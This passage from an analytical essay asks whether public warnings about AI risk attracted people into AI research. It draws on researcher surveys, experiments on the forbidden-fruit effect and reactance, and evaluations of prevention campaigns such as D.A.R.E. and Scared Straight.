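With twenty participants, the study cannot show how often fiction matters to a career in AI. The interviewers asked about leisure reading, so they were bound to hear a lot about novels. They might have heard just as much about video games or an inspiring teacher if they had asked about those. The study is good evidence that fiction can matter to a career in AI, but its only evidence about cautionary fiction is one reader of Asimov, whose stories are only partly cautionary.

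### How many researchers have heard the arguments?

The share of people in a field who have heard a warning about AI sets an upper limit on the share who joined because of it, and measuring awareness doesn't require asking about motives. If only half have ever heard that AI might be catastrophic, at most half can have joined for that reason. The true share is surely much lower, because most people who hear an argument don't change career over it.

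A survey of today's researchers will generally overstate this maximum, because it includes people who learned about AI risk from colleagues, news and conference talks after they joined the field. Someone who first heard of the problem in 2023, ten years into a career, counts as familiar with it now but didn't enter the field because of it.

In *My hobby*, the AI researcher Leo Gao describes betting his friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the world's biggest gathering of AI researchers, would not know what AGI (artificial general intelligence) was. At the 2024 conference, he stopped people in the hall and asked them what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63% knew. Some of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and at least one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". Gao asked another 115 people in 2025, who are not included in the 63% figure. Because the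 2024 sample was so small, the true share that year could have been anywhere from just under half to about three-quarters, even if he had picked people at random.

A researcher from Seoul or São Paulo might have read about killer robots and superintelligence without meeting the abbreviation AGI. Still, it would be surprising if many people had entered AI because of warnings about AGI and then couldn't say what AGI was. Gao also asked people in the street, and judged that the share of ordinary Americans who knew would round down to zero. So researchers know far more about the subject than the public does. Some may have entered AI because they had heard about AGI, but much of the gap must come from people hearing about AGI because they went into AI.

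*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives more detailed results. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four ideas from the AI safety literature. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

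| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract has a slip here. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when this was the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

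The last row is probably the most useful for judging Yudkowsky's influence, since a person is unlikely to know coherent extrapolated volition well without having read him or his followers. Only 8% knew it well, and about 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, so it seems unlikely that a large part of the field came to AI through his essays. But people can be excited by the general idea of superintelligence without learning the jargon, and even people in machine learning often don't know technical terms. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in university machine learning courses.

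Field's respondents were probably more familiar with AI risk than AI researchers as a whole. He deliberately invited fellows from a safety programme in Cambridge, and researchers who care about the topic are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Interviews by Vael Gates in early 2022 suggest a similar level of awareness. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates remarked that most interviewees had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead. In the full set of 97 interviews, 41% had heard of alignment, but about three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form. By the looser measure, warnings could have attracted up to about three-quarters of the interviewees to AI, so the figure rules out very little.

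Among Field's respondents, those who wanted AGI sooner tended to see AI as a controllable tool and to be less familiar with the safety literature. If enthusiasm for AGI came mainly from warnings, we would expect enthusiasts to know the warnings better than other people do. However, the correlations are modest, and they could also arise if warnings excited some people at first but those who went on to read the literature lost their enthusiasm.

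The principle can also fail, because a warning can recruit someone who has never heard it by influencing someone who has. If alarm about Google helped prompt Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and a student who never heard that warning then chose AI because of ChatGPT, the warning contributed to the student's choice. Familiarity surveys cannot detect this indirect influence, so they put an upper limit only on the number of people whom warnings recruited directly.

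### Few researchers put extinction first

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team ran a month-long survey that included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Of the 3,718 who wrote a reply to this question, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%).

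This measures how worried people are, which is a poor guide to what they have heard. One respondent wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but had plenty of fear about how people would use much stupider AI. That respondent had obviously heard the warnings and rejected them.

Warnings could also attract people who aren't worried, since curious students and rivals need not believe in the danger. The finding is mainly evidence against the idea that warnings recruited many careful builders, who do believe in it. If they had, presumably more than 3% of researchers would put extinction, or something close to it, at the top of their list.

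In the survey, the 51% of researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable look a little like careful builders. They were much more likely than the others to think that people should develop AI as fast as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only about 5% did, compared with 1% of the others. The argument for building AGI first depends on both believing that it is coming and fearing it. O'Donovan and colleagues do not show that the researchers who named these dangers were the ones who wanted to develop AI quickly.

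Researchers sound more worried when asked directly about extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

AI Impacts also split this answer by how long people had been in the field, which allows a rough test. Warnings became famous around 2014. If they then began attracting many people who took them seriously, newer researchers should be more worried than those who joined earlier. There is some sign of this, since 48.0% of people with at least twenty years in their current field gave extinction-like outcomes at least a 5% chance, nearly ten points below the figure for the whole sample.

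The pattern mostly disappears when the same respondents are grouped by when they started a doctorate. Those who had started by 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out, were as worried (58.5%) as the sample as a whole. Most of them can't have entered the field because of Bostrom's book, so they must have become worried later or for some other reason. Younger people may also worry more because they grew up with the topic. The test is too crude to exclude a small effect, but if warnings had drawn many worried people into the field after 2014, this comparison would probably have shown it.

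### Did people follow the breakthroughs or the warnings?

The dates when people entered AI can't easily show whether warnings attracted them, because the famous warnings came at about the same time as the famous results. Sam Altman published his blog posts warning about AI in early 2015, at almost the same time as newspapers reported on DeepMind's Atari program. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and six months later many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

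Enrolment figures cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT and the statement, which came six months apart. Universities count their students once a year, and people often choose a degree a year or more before they start it. A student who applied for a course in the autumn of 2023 had probably heard of both. Conference attendance is also hard to interpret, because companies send more staff when they have more money and many attendees entered the field years before.

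The longer history is more helpful because it includes periods with warnings but no breakthroughs. The early warnings from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not set off a rush into AI, and DeepMind still had trouble finding investors in 2010. Cook dates the gold rush in AI to about 2012, two years before Bostrom's book, and says the boom brought a surge of applications to study AI that put great pressure on teaching staff. He adds that the boom's early years centred on games such as Go and the Atari titles.

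The comparison is not entirely fair to the theory that warnings attract people to AI, since hardly anybody read the early ones. Perhaps warnings attract people only when a celebrity gives them or a breakthrough makes them believable. If warnings and breakthroughs worked together, it would be pointless to ask which caused the rush. But breakthroughs evidently attracted people before the warnings were famous, and the warnings never attracted many people by themselves.

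One researcher on I'm a Scientist was working as a software developer when they first came across machine learning, and was "kind of worried" that a machine able to teach itself might end up writing the software. That worry was about a job, not humanity, and it did not lead to a change of career. The researcher "really started to take notice" only on seeing the news about the Atari program, then began reading papers during a master's degree and started a doctorate the next year. Another contributor to the site, who had been exploring AI as a hobby, also mentioned the Atari result as an inspiration. Both remembered the Atari result, though by early 2015 they could also have seen Hawking or Musk warn about AI on the news. Two accounts can't show how thousands of other people became interested in AI.

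### Salaries and stock

Money has become a more plausible motive than it was when Etzioni was at school. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report, reports that leading researchers often move between AI companies and that pay is an important reason. Its headline is about the Anthropic chief executive's worry that staff might come for the money rather than the mission. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) divides the company's people into true believers, effective altruists and those hoping to profit when it goes public.

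High pay explains why a researcher moves from Google to Anthropic better than it explains why that researcher studied AI. Students probably care more about job prospects in general. *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, a 2019 survey by CSET at Georgetown University, asked people who had started AI doctorates in the United States which careers had interested them most when they began, allowing up to three choices. Most chose a career at an American university, and a smaller majority chose American companies, so many must have chosen both. Those who wanted company jobs could still have become interested in AI for almost any reason.

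The game-AI researchers under 30 gave commercialisation a score of 1.5 out of 5, even lower than older researchers did. Cook suggests that younger researchers have fewer connections and so fewer chances to make money from their work. They may instead be more idealistic, or less willing to admit to greed. They answered in 2022, before the very large pay offers of later years, and worked in a part of the field that commercial games companies were slow to pay for.

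Warnings have probably mattered more to ordinary recruits at some times than at others. Few people had heard them before 2012, and today people can tell from the salaries and the newspapers that AI is important. If warnings ever recruited many ordinary researchers directly, they most likely did so between those times, when the arguments were well known in some circles but AGI still seemed eccentric and there was less money in it. Nielsen's tweets about the builders he knew date from January 2021, towards the end of that period.

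### The people whom surveys miss

The surveys also mostly cover the wrong people. Nielsen was talking about people who were trying to build AGI, while the surveys count anyone who does AI research, including someone who uses neural networks to read X-rays. People trying to build AGI are a small part of the field and may have come to it by quite different routes. O'Donovan's team found that 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They also describe a survey of the American AI association in which 77% of respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

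The UCL survey could miss a few founders entirely. The researchers identified 165,226 authors and ended up with 4,260 responses. If all seven founders of Anthropic had been on the list and were as likely as anyone else to respond, there would be about a one in six chance that the survey included any of them. If warnings had recruited all seven and nobody else, the survey results would almost certainly have looked the same.

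Anthropic's ordinary staff are a better group to study. The company grew out of fear of what AI might do, so if warnings have drawn many ordinary employees into building AI, many of them probably work there. Sacher and colleagues have shown that the staff will answer questions. It would be useful to ask when each person first read or heard that AI might be catastrophic, what they were doing at the time, and what they would be doing now if they had never heard it. People are bad at answering the last question, but the first two are factual, and many employees could check their answers against old emails and reading lists.

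## Does a warning or a ban make a thing more attractive?

Unlike surveys of AI researchers, experiments can show what people would have done without a warning, at least for smaller choices. The experimenter decides at random who sees the warning and then compares the two groups. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades with violent films, video games, pop records and cream cheese. Many of them were looking for a forbidden-fruit effect, in which people want a thing more because someone has restricted it or put a warning on it. If the effect is strong and general, it could help explain why warnings might attract people to building AI.

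### The urge to win back a freedom

The usual explanation for why forbidden things attract people is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) sets out his theory in four steps. First, a person has to know that they could do something and feel able to do it. A teenager who has never heard of a film won't mind that a parent has hidden it. Second, somebody takes that freedom away, as a law against selling a product does, or threatens it, as a lecture about drinking does. Third, the threat or loss arouses reactance, an unpleasant state that psychologists now usually measure as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts about the message. Fourth, the person tries to get the freedom back.

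The most direct way to do that is to do the forbidden thing, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. For example, when the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now underage drank more. People can also encourage a friend to do the forbidden thing, insult whoever made the threat, or want the thing more without getting it. If nothing works, they may give up and stop feeling reactance.

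Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when a threat covers more of a person's freedoms, and when nothing else meets the same need. A hungry person, for example, minds losing a dish more if there is no other food. Rosenberg and colleagues report that researchers have done little to test either prediction. There is better evidence that people react against severe threats and obvious attempts to persuade them. Messages with words like "must" and "should" provoke more reactance than messages with "perhaps" and "maybe". In a 1991 study, college students drank more after a forceful message against drinking than after a gentle one. Seeing other people lose a freedom can also arouse reactance. How people feel beforehand matters too. In a 2021 study, a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain, while people who felt uncertain reacted no worse to the controlling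 message than to a supportive one.

### Curiosity, and clues about power

A warning can also attract people who don't resent advice. Victoria Bridgland, a psychologist who studies warnings on distressing material, points out in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) that these labels are often short and vague, sometimes just "TW". People then look out of curiosity, to find out what the label didn't tell them, and that curiosity should fade once they have looked.

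Other people may read a warning as information about how good or powerful a thing is. A label saying that a sauce is dangerously hot advertises it to people who like hot sauce. *Counterfinality* proposes more generally that people judge a means to be more effective at one goal because it damages another. Someone who reasons this way might assume that a medicine with horrible side effects is strong. This inference seems more relevant to AI than reactance does, because it is hard to describe AI's danger without describing its power.

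Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If people are curious, a more detailed label should attract fewer of them. If they infer that the thing is powerful or of high quality, a plain description of the danger should attract them about as much as one with advice attached. If the cause is reactance, adding the advice should increase the attraction.

### Labels on violent films and games

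In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the effect of advice by giving American college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films, some with labels about violence. Wren summarises their three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warnings made students more interested in the violent films, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the American government's chief spokesman on health. In the second, the warnings increased interest most among people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". In the third, students were more interested in films labelled "this film contains some violence" when the label added "viewer discretion is advised".

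The third result is the best evidence for reactance, because both labels gave the same information about the film. The Surgeon General result is harder to interpret. Students may have resented pressure from an authority, or they may have thought that a film must be unusually violent if the Surgeon General had commented on it.

Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues found something similar in the Netherlands in 2009. They asked 310 children aged 7 to 17 to rate invented video games based on short descriptions and the labels used on European games. HealthDay reports that children of all ages were more attracted to games with restrictive age labels, and that violence labels had an especially strong effect on boys. Children who tended to defy rules were also more drawn to games with violence labels, according to Fox News' *Study kids drawn to restricted video games*.

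Much of the forbidden-fruit effect in these studies may come from how researchers presented the products. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine earlier experiments. Five found the effect, two found it only for boys or only for one rating system, and two did not find it. Most of the nine gave people very little information about the product and drew a lot of attention to the label. Bushman and Stack printed their warnings in capital letters between asterisks. Another researcher gave students little more than a list of nine rock albums and told them that one was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain".

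One of the two experiments in which warnings did not increase appeal used real album covers with stickers of normal size. The 145 children, aged 11 to 15, liked albums less when the covers carried a sticker about explicit lyrics.

Gosselt and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They asked 657 Dutch pupils to rate the complete covers of real DVDs or games out of ten. They chose titles few children knew and put the usual symbols in their usual places. Covers without an age symbol averaged 6.00, those for which the pupil was old enough 6.02, and those for which the pupil was too young 6.01. With symbols for violence, sex and bad language, the average fell from 6.08 to 5.94, which may have been chance. The fall was clearer among pupils aged 9 to 11, from 6.45 to 6.12.

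The researchers then looked only at the 270 pupils who scored high on both reactance and sensation seeking, a taste for tension and risk. These pupils should have been the most likely to want a forbidden game, but the labels made no difference to them either. The study was large enough that, by the researchers' calculation, it was almost certain to detect an effect of the average size in earlier work. Its main weakness is that nobody checked whether the pupils noticed the symbols. The younger ones evidently did, but the teenagers may have ignored them. So the experiment is good evidence that small, familiar labels don't attract people, but weaker evidence about conspicuous ones.

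A risk warning about AI can be like either kind of label, depending on what else the listener knows. A student who read in 2014 that Stephen Hawking feared AI may have known almost nothing else about the field, like a student given one paragraph about an invented film. Someone who has used chatbots for years is more like a person who can see the whole cover. If the forbidden-fruit effect ever applied to AI, it was probably strongest among people who first heard of superintelligence from a warning.

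### Wanting something and choosing it

Most of these experiments asked people how much they wanted something, but few offered it to them. Bushman did both in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (1998). In what he presented as a taste test, he offered 360 psychology students three cream cheeses: a regular one that got 90% of its calories from fat, a lighter one and a fat-free one. A third of the students saw labels giving the fat content. Another third saw the same labels with a warning that, according to the Surgeon General, fatty food increases the risk of heart disease. The rest saw no labels. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then picked one to eat.

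Students who saw the warning wanted the fatty cheese more than those who saw only the fat content, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. They did not want it significantly more than students who saw no label. Plain information reduced the desire for fatty cheese, and adding a warning seems to have undone most of that reduction. Bushman's conclusion that warning people about fatty products "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" is misleading, because the warning backfired only by comparison with plain information.

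The students' choices of cheese are more encouraging for people who give warnings. Students who saw either label chose lower-fat cheeses than students who saw none, and the two labels had about the same effect. Measuring only desire would have made the warning look useless. By analogy, a warning could make AI work sound more exciting and still lead fewer people to apply for it.

AI warnings may deter people less well than this one did. Bushman suggests that people can tell themselves that violent television harms only other viewers, but can hardly believe that fat clogs only other people's arteries. AI is like fat in one way, since extinction would include the people who built the AI. But choosing low-fat cheese protects a student's own heart, while turning down a job at OpenAI barely changes an engineer's chance of dying in a catastrophe. And someone who wants to build AI carefully already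 thinks that the danger comes mainly from other builders, much as a viewer thinks that television harms other viewers.

### Trigger warnings

Trigger warnings tell people that material may distress them or bring back bad memories. Bridgland and two colleagues combined 12 studies of these warnings in 2023. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* reports that across the five studies that measured avoidance, people looked at distressing material about as often with a warning as without one. The warnings also made people more anxious beforehand.

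The researchers suggested that a forbidden-fruit effect might explain why people did not stay away. For that to be true, the warnings would have to attract as many people as they put off. A simpler explanation is that most people ignored the warnings, but an unchanged average is consistent with both. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by three suicide-prevention researchers, adds that a few of the individual studies found that warnings increased interest. Most of the samples consisted of trauma survivors, and the studies measured only immediate reactions.

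In a more recent study, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week of the trigger warnings they met online. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway, and said they were curious. Bridgland, who led the study, told Flinders University that trigger warnings seem to create a forbidden-fruit effect for many people. The diaries can't show that, because nobody recorded how often people looked at the same posts without warnings. People look at most of what appears on their phones. Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, gave 355 American undergraduates a passage describing physical and sexual assault and offered them a harmless alternative, and more than 96% read the distressing passage. The 90% in the diary study might well have been higher without warnings.

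The diary keepers were probably right that they felt curious. But someone can feel curious about a post that they would have opened anyway.

### When a government bans something

In 1972 Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned products containing phosphates. According to *Counterfinality*, people smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties and bought enormous quantities of it. A researcher named Mazis then asked people in Miami and in Tampa, where phosphate detergent was still legal, how well it cleaned clothes. The Miami residents rated it higher.

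Mazis explained this as reactance, and *Counterfinality* explains it as an inference that harmful products must work well. Neither is needed to explain the smuggling, since people who like a detergent will stock up before it disappears. People in Miami had to use other detergents after the ban, and if those cleaned badly, that could also explain why they rated phosphates more highly. Attitudes in Miami and Tampa differed, but Mazis could not assign people to the cities at random, so something other than the ban may have caused the difference.

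Book bans also create publicity. Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* put the book in the news for months, and many buyers may simply have wanted to know what the fuss was about. Measuring the effect of the ban itself would require a similar book that got as much coverage without anyone trying to ban it. The difference between the effects of publicity and a ban matters for AI because a famous person who warns about it creates publicity without banning anything. Warnings could attract people in the same way if publicity explains most of the sales of *Spycatcher*, but they probably attract fewer if defiance does.

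A ban on training the largest AI models would be a better parallel to Miami's detergent ban. Reactance theory predicts that it would make some engineers want to train them more. But a ban can still work if the forbidden thing is hard to get. Training a frontier model requires a data centre, which is harder to get than detergent that people could bring home in the boot of a car.

### Who responds to danger and challenge

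A minority may respond much more strongly than the average, and only a few people need to become builders for the warnings to matter. In 2003 Bushman and Joanne Cantor combined the experiments on media labels. As Gosselt and colleagues summarise them, restrictive labels put off children under eight, became more attractive with age up to about 22, and then became less attractive. The effect averaged 0.25 among males and 0.003, almost zero, among females. A large share of the people who choose to study AI are men of around twenty, so this is the group one would worry about. But the figures come from entertainment, mostly from the experiments with thin descriptions and loud labels.

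Psychologists have also tried to test how prone people are to reactance in general. In one experiment, a message saying that COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory provoked more reactance than one saying it was voluntary, but only among people who scored high on such a test. Rosenberg and colleagues report criticism that these tests explain little of how people behave and may only measure their feelings. A high score is therefore a poor way to predict who would defy a warning about AI.

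Sensation seeking is a different trait, because it doesn't depend on anything being forbidden. The questionnaire that Gosselt and colleagues gave their pupils includes the statement "Sometimes I do exciting things, even if they are dangerous". Bushman considered whether warnings might attract people by making a product seem exciting, and found this implausible for cream cheese, but it is much more plausible for superintelligence. Still, training language models is desk work and any danger lies in the future, so people who want to feel danger would find more of it in a sport like climbing. A warning seems more likely to appeal to people who want their work to be difficult and important.

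An experiment on police recruitment comes closer to this. Elizabeth Linos worked with the police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee, to send postcards to nearly 10,000 registered voters, chosen at random from about 22,000, and compared them with the voters who got none. Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* describes the four versions. In one, the department asked "Are you ready to serve?" and in another it asked what joining would mean to the reader. In the third it offered a long-term career, and in the last it asked "Are you up for the challenge?" Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) gives the share of each group who applied.

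| Postcard | Applied |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21% |
| Service | 0.32% |
| Impact | 0.44% |
| Career | 0.56% |
| Challenge | 0.60% |

The challenge postcard nearly tripled applications, and the people it attracted did as well on the entrance test as other applicants. But only 73 people applied in the whole experiment. About 15 of the roughly 2,500 people in the challenge group applied, and about 5 would have applied without a postcard. Ten extra applicants are enough to rule out pure chance, but too few to show how large the effect is.

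The career postcard did almost as well as the challenge postcard, so the result gives little reason to think that challenge has a special appeal. The results also varied between cities. The Behavioral Insights Team pooled Chattanooga with two other cities and found that challenge did better than service. In Scottsdale, Arizona, an email about challenge and one about belonging worked equally well. In Washington, a challenge postcard with a photograph of a male officer seems to have made men less likely to apply. That is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if dares attract young men.

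None of these messages described police work as dangerous. In two of the cities where the wording is known, an officer wrote that "no two days are the same" and that the job was challenging but rewarding. The experiment is relevant to the extent that a warning about AI may suggest a hard and important problem. But such a warning also tells people that the work could end in disaster, and no postcard in the experiment included that message.

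The police study also gives a reason to be careful about relying on people's stated reasons for joining. The Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers to score their reasons for taking the job, and a wish to help people in the community scored highest. Yet in Chattanooga, postcards about service did no better than sending no postcard. Perhaps the people who wanted to serve had already thought of joining the police, so they learned nothing new from a postcard. Or perhaps officers learn on the job that service is the respectable answer. Employees of AI companies who say they came to make AI safe could differ from potential recruits in both ways.

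### How far a career resembles a film

Reactance is a passing state. It may last long enough for a person to watch a forbidden film, but becoming an AI researcher requires years of study and an employer's agreement. A student's annoyance at a warning would have to last through those years. Anyone who gets a job offer has also learned a great deal about the pay, the colleagues and the work itself. By then the warning is only one of the things that person knows about AI, and Gosselt's results with covers suggest that it will have little influence.

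The early steps toward a career are much more like choosing a film. A student might watch a lecture because its title mentions extinction, become interested in the mathematics, and sign up for a course. The warning only has to get the student to watch the lecture. The experiments on labels are decent evidence about that first choice, and they suggest that a vague or forceful warning may sometimes attract more people than a dry description. None of them followed anyone for long enough to see what happened afterwards.

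The Chattanooga postcards also show that a brief message can affect real job applications. They drew only four extra applicants per thousand sent, but a famous warning about AI may reach tens of millions of people. If it drew one in every 100,000 of them into the field, it would recruit hundreds. A survey would probably miss so small an effect, but it could equally miss deterrence, and a warning that put off two people in every 100,000 would deter more people than it recruited. But the postcards asked readers to apply and gave a web address and a deadline, which hardly any risk warning does for a job in capabilities work.

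### Reactance without a ban

Taking a job at an AI company is legal, but reactance doesn't require a ban. An attempt to persuade can cause it if the listener feels that somebody is trying to take a choice away. Researchers measure this feeling by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", one of four listed in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*.

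Many AI warnings would probably do little to make building AI more attractive. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor Bostrom's book told anyone to leave a job. A speech saying that all AI researchers must stop work would be much more likely to make the work attractive. So would a proposed law against large models, particularly among engineers who think the law unjustified.

For most people, a call to ban superintelligence doesn't threaten any freedom they think they have. Brehm's theory applies only to people who feel capable of doing what the ban would stop, and few people feel capable of building a frontier model. A history student might find the call interesting or silly, but it wouldn't interfere with anything the student had planned to do.

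The people most likely to feel reactance are therefore those who already build AI or are well on their way to it. Doing more of the forbidden thing is only one way they can respond. An engineer who resents a call to stop can write an angry post about the people who made it or tell younger colleagues to ignore them, and either is easier than changing jobs or starting a company. If warnings do produce reactance in AI builders, they probably mainly make them more stubborn about their current work and less willing to listen to the next warning.

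## Which prevention campaigns have backfired, and why?

The experiments on labels followed people for minutes, but prevention campaigns can last for years, and governments have sometimes paid researchers to find out what the audience did afterwards. Several of these campaigns have a reputation for encouraging the drug use or crime they were meant to prevent, and at least one of them probably did.

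A prevention campaign backfires only if people behave worse than they would have without it. A campaign that changes nothing just wastes money. The distinction matters for AI because a warning that attracts people to building dangerous AI may do much more harm than one that everyone ignores.

### Police officers in the classroom

In D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), police officers visit schools to teach pupils about drugs and how to refuse them. The organisation behind it has operated since 1983. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* reports that D.A.R.E. reaches more than 1.2 million American pupils and about 3 million in other countries.

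The evidence mostly suggests that D.A.R.E. made no difference to children's drug use, though many people think it made them more interested in drugs. Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 American studies and found that its effect on drug use was "less than small". *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings* lists two other well-known evaluations that found no effect: a 2004 meta-analysis by West and O'Neal, and a 1999 study by Lynam and colleagues, who checked on pupils ten years after the lessons.

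D.A.R.E.'s near-zero average effect seems unlikely to be a mix of harm in some places and benefit in others, because Pan and Bai found similar results for drug use across studies. Pupils in the same class might still have reacted differently. In 2012 D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers recommended replacing the old lessons with another programme, keepin' it REAL, so the older studies are weak evidence about the effects of what officers teach now.

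### A billion dollars of advertisements

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign is a harder case. Congress gave it more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. From 1999 to 2004, the campaign bought enough advertising to reach the average young person two or three times a week. Some advertisements described marijuana's harms, and others showed teenagers how to refuse it or what to do instead. In October 2002, after disappointing early results, the organisers switched entirely to hard-hitting advertisements about those harms, aimed at 14- to 16-year-olds.

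*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) describes interviews with thousands of young people at home, up to four times each. Interviewers played advertisements on a laptop and asked which ones the young people remembered. They sometimes included one that had never aired, to check how reliable these memories were. The evaluators then compared people who remembered many advertisements with people who remembered few, adjusting for many other differences, including close friends' marijuana use and a taste for risk.

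Most of the comparisons showed no effect. The share of 12½- to 18-year-olds who had used marijuana in the past month rose from 7.8% in 2000 to 9.6% in 2002, then fell to 8.4% in 2003 and 2004. Orwin and colleagues found no evidence that the campaign caused either change. Marijuana users who remembered more advertisements were no more likely to quit.

The worrying results concern young people who had never tried marijuana. At the next round of interviews, 62.7% of those who had remembered the fewest advertisements thought that few other kids used marijuana regularly, compared with 53.5% of those who had remembered the most. The group that remembered the most was also less sure that their parents and friends would want them to avoid it. But the advertisements had no delayed effect, in either direction, on attitudes toward the drug itself, such as whether it would damage their brains or mess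 up their lives.

Whether the advertisements led anyone to try marijuana is much less certain. Over the whole campaign, 10.4% of those who remembered the fewest advertisements had started by the next round, compared with 12.1% of those who remembered the most, a gap that could easily be chance. The link was stronger, and statistically significant, for advertisements that young people remembered in the first half of 2003, soon after the campaign became harsher. But this was partly because very few people in the group that remembered the least took up marijuana in that period, which the evaluators could not explain. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, combined the interviews from that whole round and found a weaker link, which only just reached significance. They concluded that the campaign "may have had delayed unfavorable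 effects".

Orwin and colleagues list 48 delayed results for separate periods. Chance alone would make two or three of these significant, probably some in each direction. Seven were significant, all of them unfavourable. The seven are not independent, because the same teenagers answered related questions, but luck is not a very good explanation for them.

A better objection is that the evaluators did not randomly assign who saw the advertisements. Teenagers already curious about drugs may pay more attention to advertisements about them, and the evaluators could adjust only for factors they had measured. A more favourable finding has a similar weakness. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* describes a study of nearly 3,000 adolescents who watched some of the campaign's advertisements. Liking the advertisements was associated with less cannabis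 use a year later, but only among adolescents who already used it. Those who already wanted to quit were probably more likely to like the advertisements.

The campaign failed to reduce drug use and may have backfired slightly. GAO suggested that Congress consider limiting its funding. For 2008 the campaign received $60 million, less than half the amount requested.

### Afternoons in prison

The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to teenage visitors, with stories of rape and murder that were often exaggerated. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months after the visit. More than 30 places copied the prison talks. But the film had no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble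 anyway.

*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials in which researchers used a random method, or something close to it, to decide which teenagers would visit a prison. Nearly all of the teenagers were boys, and most had already been in trouble with the law. Six of the trials reported the following shares of teenagers who offended again or came to the attention of the police or courts.

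| Trial | The visit | With a visit | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | Two tours of a reformatory | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | Confrontation with prisoners | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | Time in a locked cell, then a confrontation | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | Thirteen hours of living as a prisoner | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | Confrontation with prisoners serving life | 41% | 11% |
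| California, 1983 | Three visits, with confrontations and pictures of prison violence | 81% | 67% |

A second Michigan trial found almost no difference in the share who offended. Petrosino and colleagues combined all seven trials and estimated that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.72. If 30 of every 100 boys would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one, though the true figure could plausibly range from 33 to 53.

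The New Jersey result is the most dramatic, but three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. Without that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, which is still statistically significant. If the 1967 Michigan trial is also left out, the ratio falls to roughly 1.35, which chance could explain. But there is little reason to leave out the Michigan trial. Although it had only 60 boys, it was the only trial with clearly adequate safeguards on the random assignment, and the people who collected its data did not know which boys had gone on the tours.

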